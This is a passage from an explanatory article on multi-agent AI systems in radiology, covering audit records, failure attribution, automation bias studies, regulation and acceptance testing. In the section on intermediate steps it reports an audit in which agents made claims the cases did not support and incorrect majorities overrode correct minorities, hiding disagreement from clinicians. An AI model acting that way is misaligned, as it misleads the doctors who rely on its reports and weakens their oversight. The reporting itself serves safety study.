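Salehi and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary patient newly diagnosed with lung cancer. Five agents work on the case and recommend chemotherapy instead of surgery, and the patient's oncologist asks why. One agent reads a PET scan, which shows where the body takes up a radioactive sugar that many cancers absorb.

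| Agent | What it passes on | What the oncologist would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| CT | A 3.2 cm tumour, three suspicious lymph nodes in the middle of the chest, and a possible nodule on the lining of the lung | How certain was the nodule on the lining, and what made it suspicious? |
| PET | Uptake in a bone of the lower spine, and little uptake in one of the three lymph nodes | How does the vendor's proprietary method calculate uptake? |
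| Clinical correlation | A raised tumour marker, lung function, smoking history and general fitness | How much weight did fitness get? |
| Staging | T2a N2 M1b, which is stage IVA | How did it settle the conflict over the lymph nodes, and did it receive the doubt about the lining? |
| Treatment planning | Chemotherapy, no surgery, and an MRI of the brain | Which of these facts ruled out surgery? |

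Some of these questions matter much more than others. The stage follows from published rules that a doctor can apply by hand. T describes the tumour, N the lymph nodes and M any distant spread. The notation here matches the eighth edition of the rules, under which two cancerous nodes in that position give the same N2 as three, so the conflict between CT and PET doesn't change the stage. If the spinal lesion is harmless but the nodule on the lining is cancer, the patient is still at stage IVA. If both are harmless, the stage falls to IIIA, where surgery is sometimes an option.

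The oncologist should therefore check the spine and the lining first, perhaps with another scan or a biopsy, which doesn't require knowing how either imaging agent works. But a lower stage might not change the advice if the treatment agent had ruled out surgery because the patient was too frail. To find out whether it would, someone could remove the spinal lesion and the nodule from the staging agent's input and rerun the last two agents.

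The case is a thought experiment, and Salehi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study the failures of real systems.

### Two agents that are each "80% interpretable"

Salehi and colleagues also argue that a system of two "80% interpretable" agents is less than 80% interpretable. Whether this is true depends on what the percentage means.

Suppose a radiologist can correctly explain 80 of every 100 outputs from each of two agents. If the outputs she can't explain occur independently in the two agents, she can explain both agents' outputs in 64 of 100 cases. If she must also explain how the first agent's output affected the second, and can do so in 90% of those 64 cases, the figure falls to about 58. But if both agents are hard to explain in the same 20 cases, and the link between them is always obvious, she can still explain 80.

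The percentage could instead be an average rating in a survey of radiologists, or the share of a model's behaviour that known features account for. Multiplying two such numbers would be meaningless. Interpretability has no agreed unit, and Salehi and colleagues don't propose one, so their figures are only illustrative.

A network can be easier to explain than one of its parts. In the staging case, the tumour's size is the only output of the CT agent that affects the "T2a". An oncologist who measures 3.2 centimetres on the scan can fully justify that part of the stage without knowing how the agent outlined the tumour.

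Explaining every component is not enough to explain the network's result, because the messages, rules and timing also affect it. How much this matters depends on the design. Salehi and colleagues accept that the problem would be less severe if agents worked independently and a simple rule combined their outputs.

### The case for splitting a task

Designers of agent systems argue that dividing a task among several components can make the result easier to inspect. A single vision-language model turns an X-ray into a report without showing any intermediate result. If separate programs outline the heart, outline the chest and compare their widths, a radiologist can check both outlines and the arithmetic before accepting that the heart is enlarged.

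Lou, Yang and colleagues (2026) claim in *CXRAgent* that solving a task in steps makes a diagnosis more transparent. Their chest X-ray agent includes a validator that lists the image evidence for and against each tool's statement, such as "fluid around the lung", and how reliable it seems. *RadAgents* (2025) divides chest X-ray reading among seven agents and saves their outlines, measurements, retrieved examples and written reasons. Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues (2026), in *RadAgent*, attach a list of the agent's decisions and tool calls to every chest CT report. *MedTRACE* (2026) stores tool outputs in a traceable memory and notes that earlier medical agents gave limited support for organising them.

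*EviAgent* (2026) shows how such a log can help. The agent wrote a chest X-ray report that put an abnormality in the wrong place and diagnosed too much disease. According to the log, a locating tool had confined the abnormality to the left lung, a classifier had reported oedema, and the planning model had copied both into the report. The paper concludes that the imaging tools were at fault, so a developer would know where to look. However, the log doesn't show why the classifier reported oedema, and it helps only once someone knows the report is wrong.

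A developer can check from a log whether a tool call happened and what it returned, but the explanations a model writes between calls are no more reliable than its other written reasoning. *CT-Navigator* (2026) trained a CT agent on 8,904 example sequences of reading and tool use. Radiologists supplied the examples of how to move through the images, but a GPT model generated the examples of how to use tools. An agent trained this way may produce orderly steps partly because it has learned to imitate them.

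Good evidence that these displays help radiologists is hard to find. Lou and colleagues mainly report accuracy, such as 67.0% on one set of chest X-ray questions and 75.6% on another. Roschewitz and colleagues compare their agent's reports with those of another model. Neither set of results shows whether a radiologist who sees the intermediate steps catches more errors than one who sees only the report.

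There is better evidence that intermediate steps contain errors worth finding. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an auditing program run on 14,400 medical cases, with and without images, handled by six designs of multi-agent system. In 16.6% of cases, an agent made a factual or visual claim that the case didn't support. On VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, the figure was 36.1%. In one pathology case, an agent misread a specimen label as a surgical clamp, and the later discussion built on that mistake. The mistake couldn't be detected from the agent's answer alone, because the answer was correct.

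The auditor also found that in 5.1% of cases, an incorrect majority had overridden a correct minority. A radiologist who saw only the agreed answer would not have known that any agent disagreed. These rates are uncertain because medical experts rejected 48 of the 200 flags they checked and found six failures among 200 unflagged examples.

Radiologists don't have time to read every message between agents. Three members of the Mayo team, writing for SIIM, a society for imaging informatics, warn against overwhelming clinicians with detail. Salehi and colleagues propose a short explanation for routine cases, more detail when the system's confidence is low, and a full account when someone disputes the result. The second level depends on confidence falling when the system is likely to be wrong. In the skin-lesion experiment described earlier, the agent's confidence stayed high when most of its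 answers were wrong.

### What a record must hold

An investigator can check only the steps that somebody saved. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded general-purpose agent systems in unusual detail. They saved each system's task, code, prompts and tools, along with which agent acted at every step, everything it had received, what it produced and the details of any tool calls. Their recording software sat between the agents and the language model and copied the traffic, so they didn't have to modify the agents. A hospital could do something similar at its orchestrator.

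To reconstruct the report on the woman's chest CT, an investigator would need:

- **The exact images.** This means the identifiers of each series that each program received, and a digital fingerprint of the pixels to show whether anyone has changed them since.
- **Versions.** The record should cover every model and program, including the scanner's reconstruction software.
- **Thresholds and rules.** These include each detector's operating point and the orchestrator's routing rules on that day.
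- **Intermediate outputs.** The record should hold scores, outlines and measurements, even those that a later program discarded.
- **Prompts.** The investigator needs the full text that each language model received, including any passages from the patient's health record.
- **Times.** These show when each input arrived and when each program started and finished.
- **Human edits.** The record should show what the radiologist saw, what she changed and when she signed.

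Records of a system's work can easily leave out the inputs each component received. Chen and colleagues examined an older collection of 184 failures that recorded only the agents' outputs. They judged that in at least 21% of these failures, a developer could not reliably determine what had gone wrong. For example, if the report writer omits the woman's nodule and the record contains only the draft, nobody can tell whether the report writer failed to use the measurement or never received it.

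A complete record also contains a great deal of private information, so the hospital has to protect it as carefully as the image archive.

### Why a rerun may differ

Running the network again on the same scan may not reproduce the original result. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different drafts. Setting the randomness to zero helps but doesn't always remove the differences. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on the hardware or on how busy the server is. This can be enough to move a score from 0.4999 to 0.5001, across a threshold of 0.5.

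By the time someone investigates, the archive may contain a newer scan, the health record may have new notes, and the provider may have replaced the language model. If the report writer originally ran before the nodule measurement arrived, a rerun with every result already in the archive will produce a better draft and hide the fault.

Even a perfect record therefore doesn't guarantee an identical rerun, so the hospital has to save the intermediate outputs as they are produced. Repeated reruns are still useful. If the report writer omits the nodule in 3 of 20 reruns with the original inputs, the hospital knows that the omission can recur and can roughly estimate how often.

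### Finding the step that failed

Salehi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had forensic tools to tell whether an error came from one agent, from communication between agents or from their joint behaviour. Researchers have since measured how well people and programs can do part of this. All the tests described here used general tasks such as web research and programming, so the percentages can't be applied directly to radiology.

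Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected the 184 failures that Chen and colleagues later re-examined. They defined the decisive error as the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts each spent 23 to 31 hours looking for these errors and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. The best automated method for naming the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time. The best method for naming the exact step was right 14.2% of the time, barely above the roughly 12% expected from random guessing.

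Better records improved the results. Chen and colleagues tested 220 new failures, using a language-model agent that could search the record.

| What the investigating agent could use | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Full record and reruns | 67% | 33% |

In these tests, the investigating agent knew the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, it identified the right step from the full record only 26% of the time. A hospital investigating a disputed scan may not know the correct diagnosis either.

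An error is often hard to locate because its effects are more obvious than the error itself. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, describes mistakes that spread through several exchanges before anyone notices a failure. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, try to correct for this. Their method gives each step a suspicion score, then adds part of the scores of later steps to the earlier steps they relied on:

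new score = own score + γ × (weighted average of later scores),

where γ is between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent picks the wrong CT series at step 2, which scores 1.0, and a measurement visibly fails at step 5, which scores 1.6. Step 5 looks like the cause. If γ is 0.8 and only step 5 relied on step 2, the score of step 2 rises to 1.0 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2.28, and it becomes the main suspect.

With one language model, the method found the faulty step in 23% to 62% of failures, depending on the test set. On the two parts of Zhang and colleagues' collection, it scored 48% and 34%, while their own methods using GPT-4o scored at most 22% and 14%. This is clear progress within about a year and a half, but the method was still wrong in most cases on four of the five test sets. Choosing settings such as γ also requires some failures in which a person has already found the faulty step.

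*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) objects that a failure may have no single correct step to blame. Three experts marked every step that they thought contributed to the failure in each of 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. Language models did much better than chance at ranking the steps that most of the experts had marked. The team concludes that earlier tests underestimated the models. That is partly convincing, although disagreement can also mean that some of the experts were wrong.

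Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a cause. Suppose the woman's nodule is missing from the report because the detector gave it a low score and the report writer drops findings with low scores. Correcting either step would have put the nodule in the report. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the detector is at fault because its error came first. Chen and colleagues instead blame a later component if its job was to catch the error. In a hospital, the radiologist would be at fault under their rule for almost any mistake in a signed report, since checking the draft is her job. To prevent the next error, a hospital would do better to list every step where a correction would have worked.

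Finding these steps should be easier in today's radiology networks than in the systems researchers tested. A chain with fixed rules has few steps, and many of its outputs are numbers or outlines. An investigator can replace one output at a time with the correct one, rerun the rest of the chain, and check whether the report is now correct.

Statistics across many failures may be more useful to a department with many cases than verdicts on individual ones. Zhang and colleagues' methods were often wrong about single failures in one widely used agent system, but all of them correctly identified which agent had caused the most failures. A hospital could use such a result to decide which program to test first.

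### Components that the hospital can't open

These methods work best when the investigator can see and rerun every component. A hospital usually can't do that with commercial products. It can save the images it sends to a vendor's clot detector and the result it gets back, but not the steps in between. This is partly why the rejected images in the clot-detector evaluation described earlier remained unexplained. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues can use a separate open model to analyse a closed system's logs, but that model has access only to the logs.

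Responsibility is divided as well. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that agents from different organisations can fail together in ways that no single organisation's controls can address. An organisation that runs every agent can inspect and change the whole system, but when several organisations supply agents, each can change only its own, and they need shared rules for the rest.

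A hospital can use its contracts to make results easier to trace. It can require each vendor to return the software version, threshold and raw score with every result, and to keep old versions available for investigations. But a vendor that builds its report-writing software on another company's language model may be unable to guarantee access to old versions.

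## What explanations do for radiologists' decisions

The radiologist who signs the report on the woman's chest CT is the last check in the network. Suppose 5% of the AI results that reach the radiologist are wrong. If she catches 80% of these errors, 1% of the results in her signed reports are wrong (5% × 0.2), compared with 2.5% if she catches only half.

She may also overrule results that were right. In the earlier notation, *a* is the share of results that are right when they reach her, *c* the share of right ones she leaves alone, and *r* the share of wrong ones she repairs. The share still wrong after her check is

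(1 − *a*) × (1 − *r*) + *a* × (1 − *c*).

Suppose 5% of an AI system's results are wrong. If a radiologist corrects half of those errors but wrongly overrules 2% of the correct results, 4.4% of the results she signs are still wrong, which is hardly an improvement. An explanation of an AI result makes patients safer if it helps her correct more errors without overruling more correct results.

### How a wrong AI result affects the reader

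Automation bias lowers *r* in two ways. In an error of omission, the radiologist misses something because the AI didn't mark it, as could happen with the woman's nodule. In an error of commission, the radiologist accepts a false finding that the AI marked, such as a clot that isn't there, and the patient takes unnecessary blood thinners. Algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency that Brady and colleagues also describe, lowers *c* because people reject the algorithm's output.

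For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggested grades that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Graded correctly, suggestion right | Graded correctly, suggestion wrong |
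|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists graded fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions against applying these figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. Every reading came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how often the radiologists would have graded the same mammograms wrongly without one.

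A later experiment, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), did include unaided readings and used a real product. Ten NHS screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. The AI had missed a cancer in 14 of the cases and raised a false alarm in another 14. On the missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also looked at slightly fewer points per second in these cases. Everyone read without AI first, so the study can't fully separate the effect of the AI from that of a second reading.

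False alarms had the opposite effect, with median specificity rising from 21% to 39% in those 14 cases. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when working alone, but only two did with AI. The AI had marked three areas but scored them only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, which may have reassured the readers.

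A false AI finding can mislead less experienced radiologists more easily than experienced ones. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested nine radiologists on 20 scans of the brain's arteries, half of which had at least one false AI finding. Without AI, the three least experienced radiologists were certain there was no aneurysm at the site of the false finding in 19 of 30 readings. With AI, that number fell to 7, and their recommendations for a follow-up MRI rose from 9 to 21. The three most experienced radiologists were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. The AI also raised the least experienced group's sensitivity from 69% to 100%.

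Agreement with a wrong AI isn't always automation bias, because the reader might have made the same mistake alone. Some studies still count it that way, such as *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, which counts any answer that matches the AI's incorrect suggestion. A randomised trial in lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), shows how much this can matter. Doctors examined tissue samples with AI help 5,264 times, and the AI was wrong in 120 of them. The doctors agreed with the wrong answer in 93 of those 120 readings, but their unaided diagnosis had also been wrong in 81 of the 93, and they had changed from right to wrong in only 12.

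That is reassuring about automation bias, but not about how well doctors catch the AI's errors. They disagreed with the AI in at most 27 of the 120 readings in which it was wrong, mostly because the difficult samples were difficult for them too. A radiologist and an AI can fail on the same case for the same reason that two detectors can. To tell shared difficulty from undue influence, a hospital would have to record the radiologist's decision before and after the AI result appears, as *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends.

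### Heat maps

Two experiments with heat maps had different results. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* (2023), Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues gave 92 radiologists 15 mammograms to grade. A mock AI suggested a grade for each breast, and 8 of its 30 suggestions were wrong. Some radiologists could see only the suggestion. Others could also open a heat map, or a heat map and a chart of how features such as a lump's shape and the patient's age had supposedly influenced the AI.

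The radiologists were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong, and the explanations made no significant difference. Overall they were right 64% of the time, compared with 73% for the mock AI, so their review introduced more errors than it corrected. They opened the chart for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases. In a second part of the study, some radiologists first watched a video about the pitfalls of medical AI, but this made no significant difference either.

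In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (2026), Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues found that heat maps roughly halved how often radiologists followed the AI's wrong grades. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times: alone, with AI, and with AI plus Grad-CAM heat maps. The team had shifted 30% of the AI's grades by one category without telling the radiologists. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, when the AI's grade appeared before the radiologists had decided, they followed the wrong grade in 36.1% of cases without heat maps and 17.8% with them. When it appeared afterwards, they changed a correct grade to match it in 33.9% of cases without heat maps and 17.2% with them. Having radiologists decide first therefore offered little protection.

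Every radiologist did the heat-map readings last, so practice with the cases or with the AI may explain part of the improvement. The wrong grades were also artificial. If the heat maps still reflected the AI's original output, a radiologist could have noticed that a high grade came with an unremarkable map. A real false alarm is likely to come with a map that fits it, as Chapagai and colleagues found with chest X-rays. A senior radiologist drew the heat maps in the 2023 experiment by hand, so they were no more realistic.

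Neither experiment gives much reason to expect explanations to help radiologists catch errors of omission. Most explanations accompany a finding, so if the detector misses the woman's nodule, the radiologist will usually see no explanation at that spot.

### Outlined findings and comparison cases

A simple outline shows the radiologist where to look but isn't meant to explain how the model works. In the experiment behind *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, doctors read eight chest X-rays with correct advice, either with or without marks showing the finding. Morton reports in *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* that the marks significantly improved the accuracy of internal and emergency medicine doctors. Radiologists improved slightly, but not significantly. Because all the advice was correct, the experiment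 couldn't show whether marks help doctors catch incorrect advice.

An online experiment in 2022 did include wrong advice. It showed 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, either outlined findings or comparison cases, which placed a typical X-ray of the suggested disease beside the patient's. With correct advice, the physicians were right 92.8% of the time with outlines and 85.3% with comparison cases. With wrong advice, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Outlines also led physicians to follow the advice more quickly, whether or not it was correct.

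The simulated AI's advice came with a stated confidence between 65% and 94%. When the advice was correct, outlines helped radiologists more than comparison cases did only if the stated confidence was low, and helped the other physicians more only if it was high.

### Written reasons

How a language model explains its advice affects how often doctors follow it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. Some worked alone. The rest received advice from the older model GPT-4 as a brief answer, a list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model, or as its first choice if it gave a list.

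| Form of advice | Diagnosis and explanation right | Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | Diagnosis and explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's errors. The table supports this when the reasoning is compared with the list of five diagnoses, which may have discouraged radiologists from considering others. But radiologists who saw the brief answer followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw the reasoning, so that comparison doesn't support the conclusion.

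The step-by-step advice was also more accurate, at 80% compared with 75% for the brief answers. Among the cases where all three forms of advice were right or all three were wrong, the step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. That comparison leaves out the cases in which the form of the advice mattered most, so it doesn't rule out a benefit.

A well-written rationale can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In an experiment covered in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* (2026), ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases with help from GPT-5 or GPT-4o. Better-written rationales made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions, but also made the odds of accepting wrong ones 1.71 times as high. If readers would otherwise have accepted 30% of wrong suggestions, that increase would raise the share to 42%.

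In one case from this experiment, the patient had a solitary fibrous tumour on the lining of the lung, but the model suggested synovial sarcoma. Its rationale was rated 4 out of 5, and four of the five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis. Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept wrong suggestions.

Across medicine, the results are just as mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviews 13 studies of whether explanations improved performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that explanations made performance worse. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) offers a partial reason. Explanations helped people when the explanation and the AI were both right or both wrong, and did harm when only one was right. An explanation is therefore most useful if it looks wrong whenever the AI is wrong, rather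 than making a false diagnosis persuasive.

### Validate the tool or explain each result?

Some radiologists think hospitals should rely on testing rather than on explanations of individual results. In *Inside the Algorithm* (Orenstein, 2023), Raym Geis, who led the 2019 joint statement, argues that an overworked radiologist has no time to investigate why each output is right or wrong, and that it matters more whether the model's results are trustworthy now and will remain so. A test on 1,000 local scans gives a department an error rate, which no explanation of a single scan can provide. In the same article, the radiologist Eliot Siegel compares AI to drugs, which doctors also prescribe without fully knowing how they work. On this view, an unreliable explanation is worse than none, because it gives the radiologist a false reason to stop looking.

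The opposing view is that an error rate for a group of patients doesn't tell a doctor whether the algorithm is right about one of them. If the clot detector is right on 95% of scans, the radiologist still doesn't know whether this scan is among the other 5%. Siegel says that explanations would help him most when he disagrees with an algorithm. Without them, a radiologist can only weigh her own judgement against a score. Explanations also help a department learn from errors. If it knows that its detector mistook a vein for a clotted artery, it can look for the same mistake in other patients. A patient who asks why she needs a lung biopsy should also get an answer specific to her own lung.

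Radiologists can feel pressure to agree with the AI. Two of the radiologists in Kim and colleagues' experiment said they would feel obliged to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it. Another said that radiologists who disagree with the AI have to justify their decision to the doctors who ordered the scan.

For catching errors, the experiments mostly favour testing. Pesapane and colleagues' result is the best evidence for explanations, but it needs repeating with real AI errors and with the conditions in random order. Tests have to include radiologists using the tool, because a test of the AI alone would count the 14 cancers that it missed in Taib and colleagues' study, but not the additional harm when readers then overlooked more of them. In an editorial quoted in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), the radiologist Paola Clauser considers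 regular testing at each institution the most reliable remedy, because even experienced radiologists may not notice when an update changes how well an AI performs.

These experiments measured diagnoses, not whether departments learned from errors or patients got better answers, so they don't refute the case for giving reasons. But the reasons a radiologist needs for those purposes don't have to describe the model's calculations. If the program marks the woman's nodule and reports that it has grown from 5 to 8 millimetres, the radiologist can measure it on both scans, then dispute the finding or explain it to the patient without knowing how the detector produced its score.

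### Time pressure and many alerts

Checking a finding takes time, and hospitals often buy AI to save time. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds with AI. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* reports faster reading without better diagnoses. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found that radiologists were significantly more accurate on cases where they spent more time than average, though faster reading isn't necessarily careless.

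Extra alerts can use up the time that AI saves. In Taib and colleagues' study, the median reading time was 25 seconds for mammograms without AI marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more, according to AuntMinnie. All the marks came from one program, so the study doesn't show what happens when several programs disagree. The ten tools in the earlier example produced 50 false alerts per 100 normal scans. If each alert took a minute to check, the radiologist would spend 50 minutes on them, and reading an explanation for each would add to that time.

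*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 sites in Germany, where two radiologists read each examination and could choose to use AI. If a radiologist using the AI called an examination normal but the AI had classified it as highly suspicious, an alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, radiologists saw such alerts in 2,233 examinations (0.9%). They accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The median reading time was 99 seconds for these highly suspicious examinations and 30 seconds for examinations that the AI had not classified.

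### When AI reads some studies alone

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* explains that a screening service can use AI as an assistant, as one of two independent readers, or as a triage tool that sorts examinations by risk. When AI is one of the two independent readers, a person still does the other reading, and automation bias can't affect that reading if the service hides the AI's result from them. If a triage tool removes examinations from human reading, *r* is zero for those examinations, and any cancer the AI misses in them goes undetected at that visit.

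The German AI tagged 154,891 examinations in the AI group as normal, 59.4% of the total. Radiologists still read them, taking a median of 16 seconds each, and found 20 cancers. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read these examinations. Those 20 cancers would have gone undetected, but compared with the group without AI, the AI group would still have had a 16.7% higher detection rate (17.6% in the actual study) and a 15% lower recall rate.

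Careful human reading might also have found more than the 20 cancers. The AI scored the examinations in the group without AI too, but radiologists couldn't see its tags. They found 25 cancers among the 107,164 examinations it classified as normal, or about 23 per 100,000, compared with 13 per 100,000 in the AI group. Radiologists may have read less carefully when they saw a "normal" tag. But the numbers are small, and radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups of women may have differed.

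The radiologists in the AI group found only one cancer in about 7,700 such examinations. People miss a larger share of cancers as cancers become rarer, according to the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe, quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025). A human check on the examinations that an AI considers normal is therefore likely to be weak, and removing it may lead to few additional missed cancers while the AI works as expected.

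The risk is greater if the AI's behaviour changes. When the Scottish mammography machines received new software, the AI's recall rate tripled, and people could see the extra recalls. If an upgrade lowered the AI's scores instead, cancers would move into the group that radiologists don't read, so no radiologist would notice them.

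## Testing on site, monitoring and falling back

If a scanner upgrade lowers an AI program's scores, regulators are unlikely to notice. They assess a product before it goes on sale, mostly from the manufacturer's own tests. The hospital has the scanner, the patients and the other programs, so it has to do most of the checking.

### What an authorisation covers

The FDA sets no general minimum accuracy for radiology AI. Under the 510(k) route, it compares a clot detector with an earlier product for a stated use, such as flagging suspected clots on contrast chest CTs. For triage software, FDA rules also require results from testing the program on its own and a description of the test data. The FDA can judge robustness only for the conditions those data cover. If the manufacturer tested scans from three makes of scanner, the FDA can compare performance across those three but can't judge it on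 a fourth. Section 524B covers security separately.

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires software to perform repeatably and reliably in its intended use. Manufacturers must limit the harm from a single fault and state what IT security the hospital needs. For most AI devices, a notified body, an independent organisation that governments appoint to check products, reviews the evidence before sale. The AI Act adds rules for "high-risk" systems. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, these rules cover a medical device if it is an AI system, or uses one as a safety component, and needs a notified body's assessment, which includes the vast majority of AI-enabled devices.

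Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Manufacturers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems, and the article mentions backups as one way to achieve this. Where appropriate, manufacturers must also guard against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes.

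The article doesn't define "appropriate". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. Technical standards could supply some of the missing detail, and a manufacturer who follows an official EU standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. But the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest, according to *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025), a timeline that is kept up to date.

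The high-risk rules don't yet apply to medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed their start by a year, to 2 August 2028, partly because the standards were late. A nodule detector that goes on the market before then stays outside the rules unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose makers and users must comply by 2 August 2030. This could include detectors intended for public hospitals, if those hospitals count as public authorities.

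The rules may also be cut back before they take effect. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which AI Act requirements it will limit because device law already gives equal protection, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*. As part of a separate reform of device law, the European Parliament's public health committee voted on 3 December 2026 to support removing requirements that the two laws duplicate, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee also wants to exempt some product updates from a full new assessment, which would leave hospitals with more to check themselves.

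### Who checks the combination

Suppose the woman's hospital buys its nodule detector, measuring program and report writer from three companies and writes the orchestrator's rules itself. Each product has its own authorisation, but neither the FDA nor a notified body would normally examine them together, because no company has submitted them that way. The orchestrator may not count as a medical device if it only moves and stores files.

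Under European device law, if a manufacturer intends its device for use with other equipment, the whole combination must be safe, and the instructions must list any restrictions. A company that sells several authorised devices as one system must check that they are compatible. This duty doesn't apply to a hospital that connects products for its own use, because it isn't selling a system. And a manufacturer whose instructions allow "any DICOM-compatible nodule detector" can't have tested its device with every one.

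Manufacturers also have duties after sale. The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) is guidance on how device law and the AI Act fit together. A summary by the consultancy OpenRegulatory, also titled *MDCG 2025-6*, lists interactions with other AI systems among what manufacturers must monitor. Such monitoring could help find faults like the one described earlier, in which a detector's tighter boxes shortened another company's measurements. But the maker of the measuring program would have to know which detector the hospital uses and see its output.

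The AI Act also requires written agreements between a manufacturer and the suppliers of components it builds into its product, and the 2026 amendment added fines for breaking this rule. The rule should help when report-writing software runs on another company's language model, but not when a hospital connects two finished products itself. Unless one company sells the whole chain, the hospital is usually the only organisation able to test it.

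### Acceptance testing

Before using a new program, a hospital can run it on stored scans for which it already knows the answer. The clot detector in the earlier invented test had a sensitivity of 90%, but with only 50 clots the 95% confidence interval runs from 79% to 96%. To measure a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points either way, the hospital needs about

1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138 clots.

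If 5% of patients have a clot, collecting 138 scans with clots takes nearly 2,800 consecutive scans. Picking 138 scans whose reports mention a clot would be faster, but it would leave out the clots radiologists missed. Those are probably harder for the detector too, so the test would tend to overstate the detector's sensitivity. The hospital also needs enough scans from each scanner, because testing on scans from the main scanner doesn't measure how well the detector works on scans from the mobile one.

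Staff should also test the connections. They can send studies through the real network and check that the right series reaches each program, and that the result returns to the right patient before a radiologist would normally open the scan. They should cause failures on purpose, for example by switching off the nodule detector, renaming a series at the scanner or delaying a result by ten minutes. If the radiologist's screen looks the same with the detector off as after a negative result, the hospital has found a serious fault before any patient was at risk.

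Programs that depend on each other need to be tested together. For example, a hospital might have 100 scans with nodules that radiologists have marked and measured. The measuring program might get 92 diameters right to within a millimetre when it starts from the radiologists' marks, but only 81 when it starts from the nodule detector's output. The detector's missed nodules and off-centre marks account for the difference, and the measuring program's published accuracy would not reflect these errors.

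### Silent running

In silent running, a program analyses new patients' scans, but the people treating those patients don't see the results. This tests the program on current scanners and patients, which a test on stored scans can't do.

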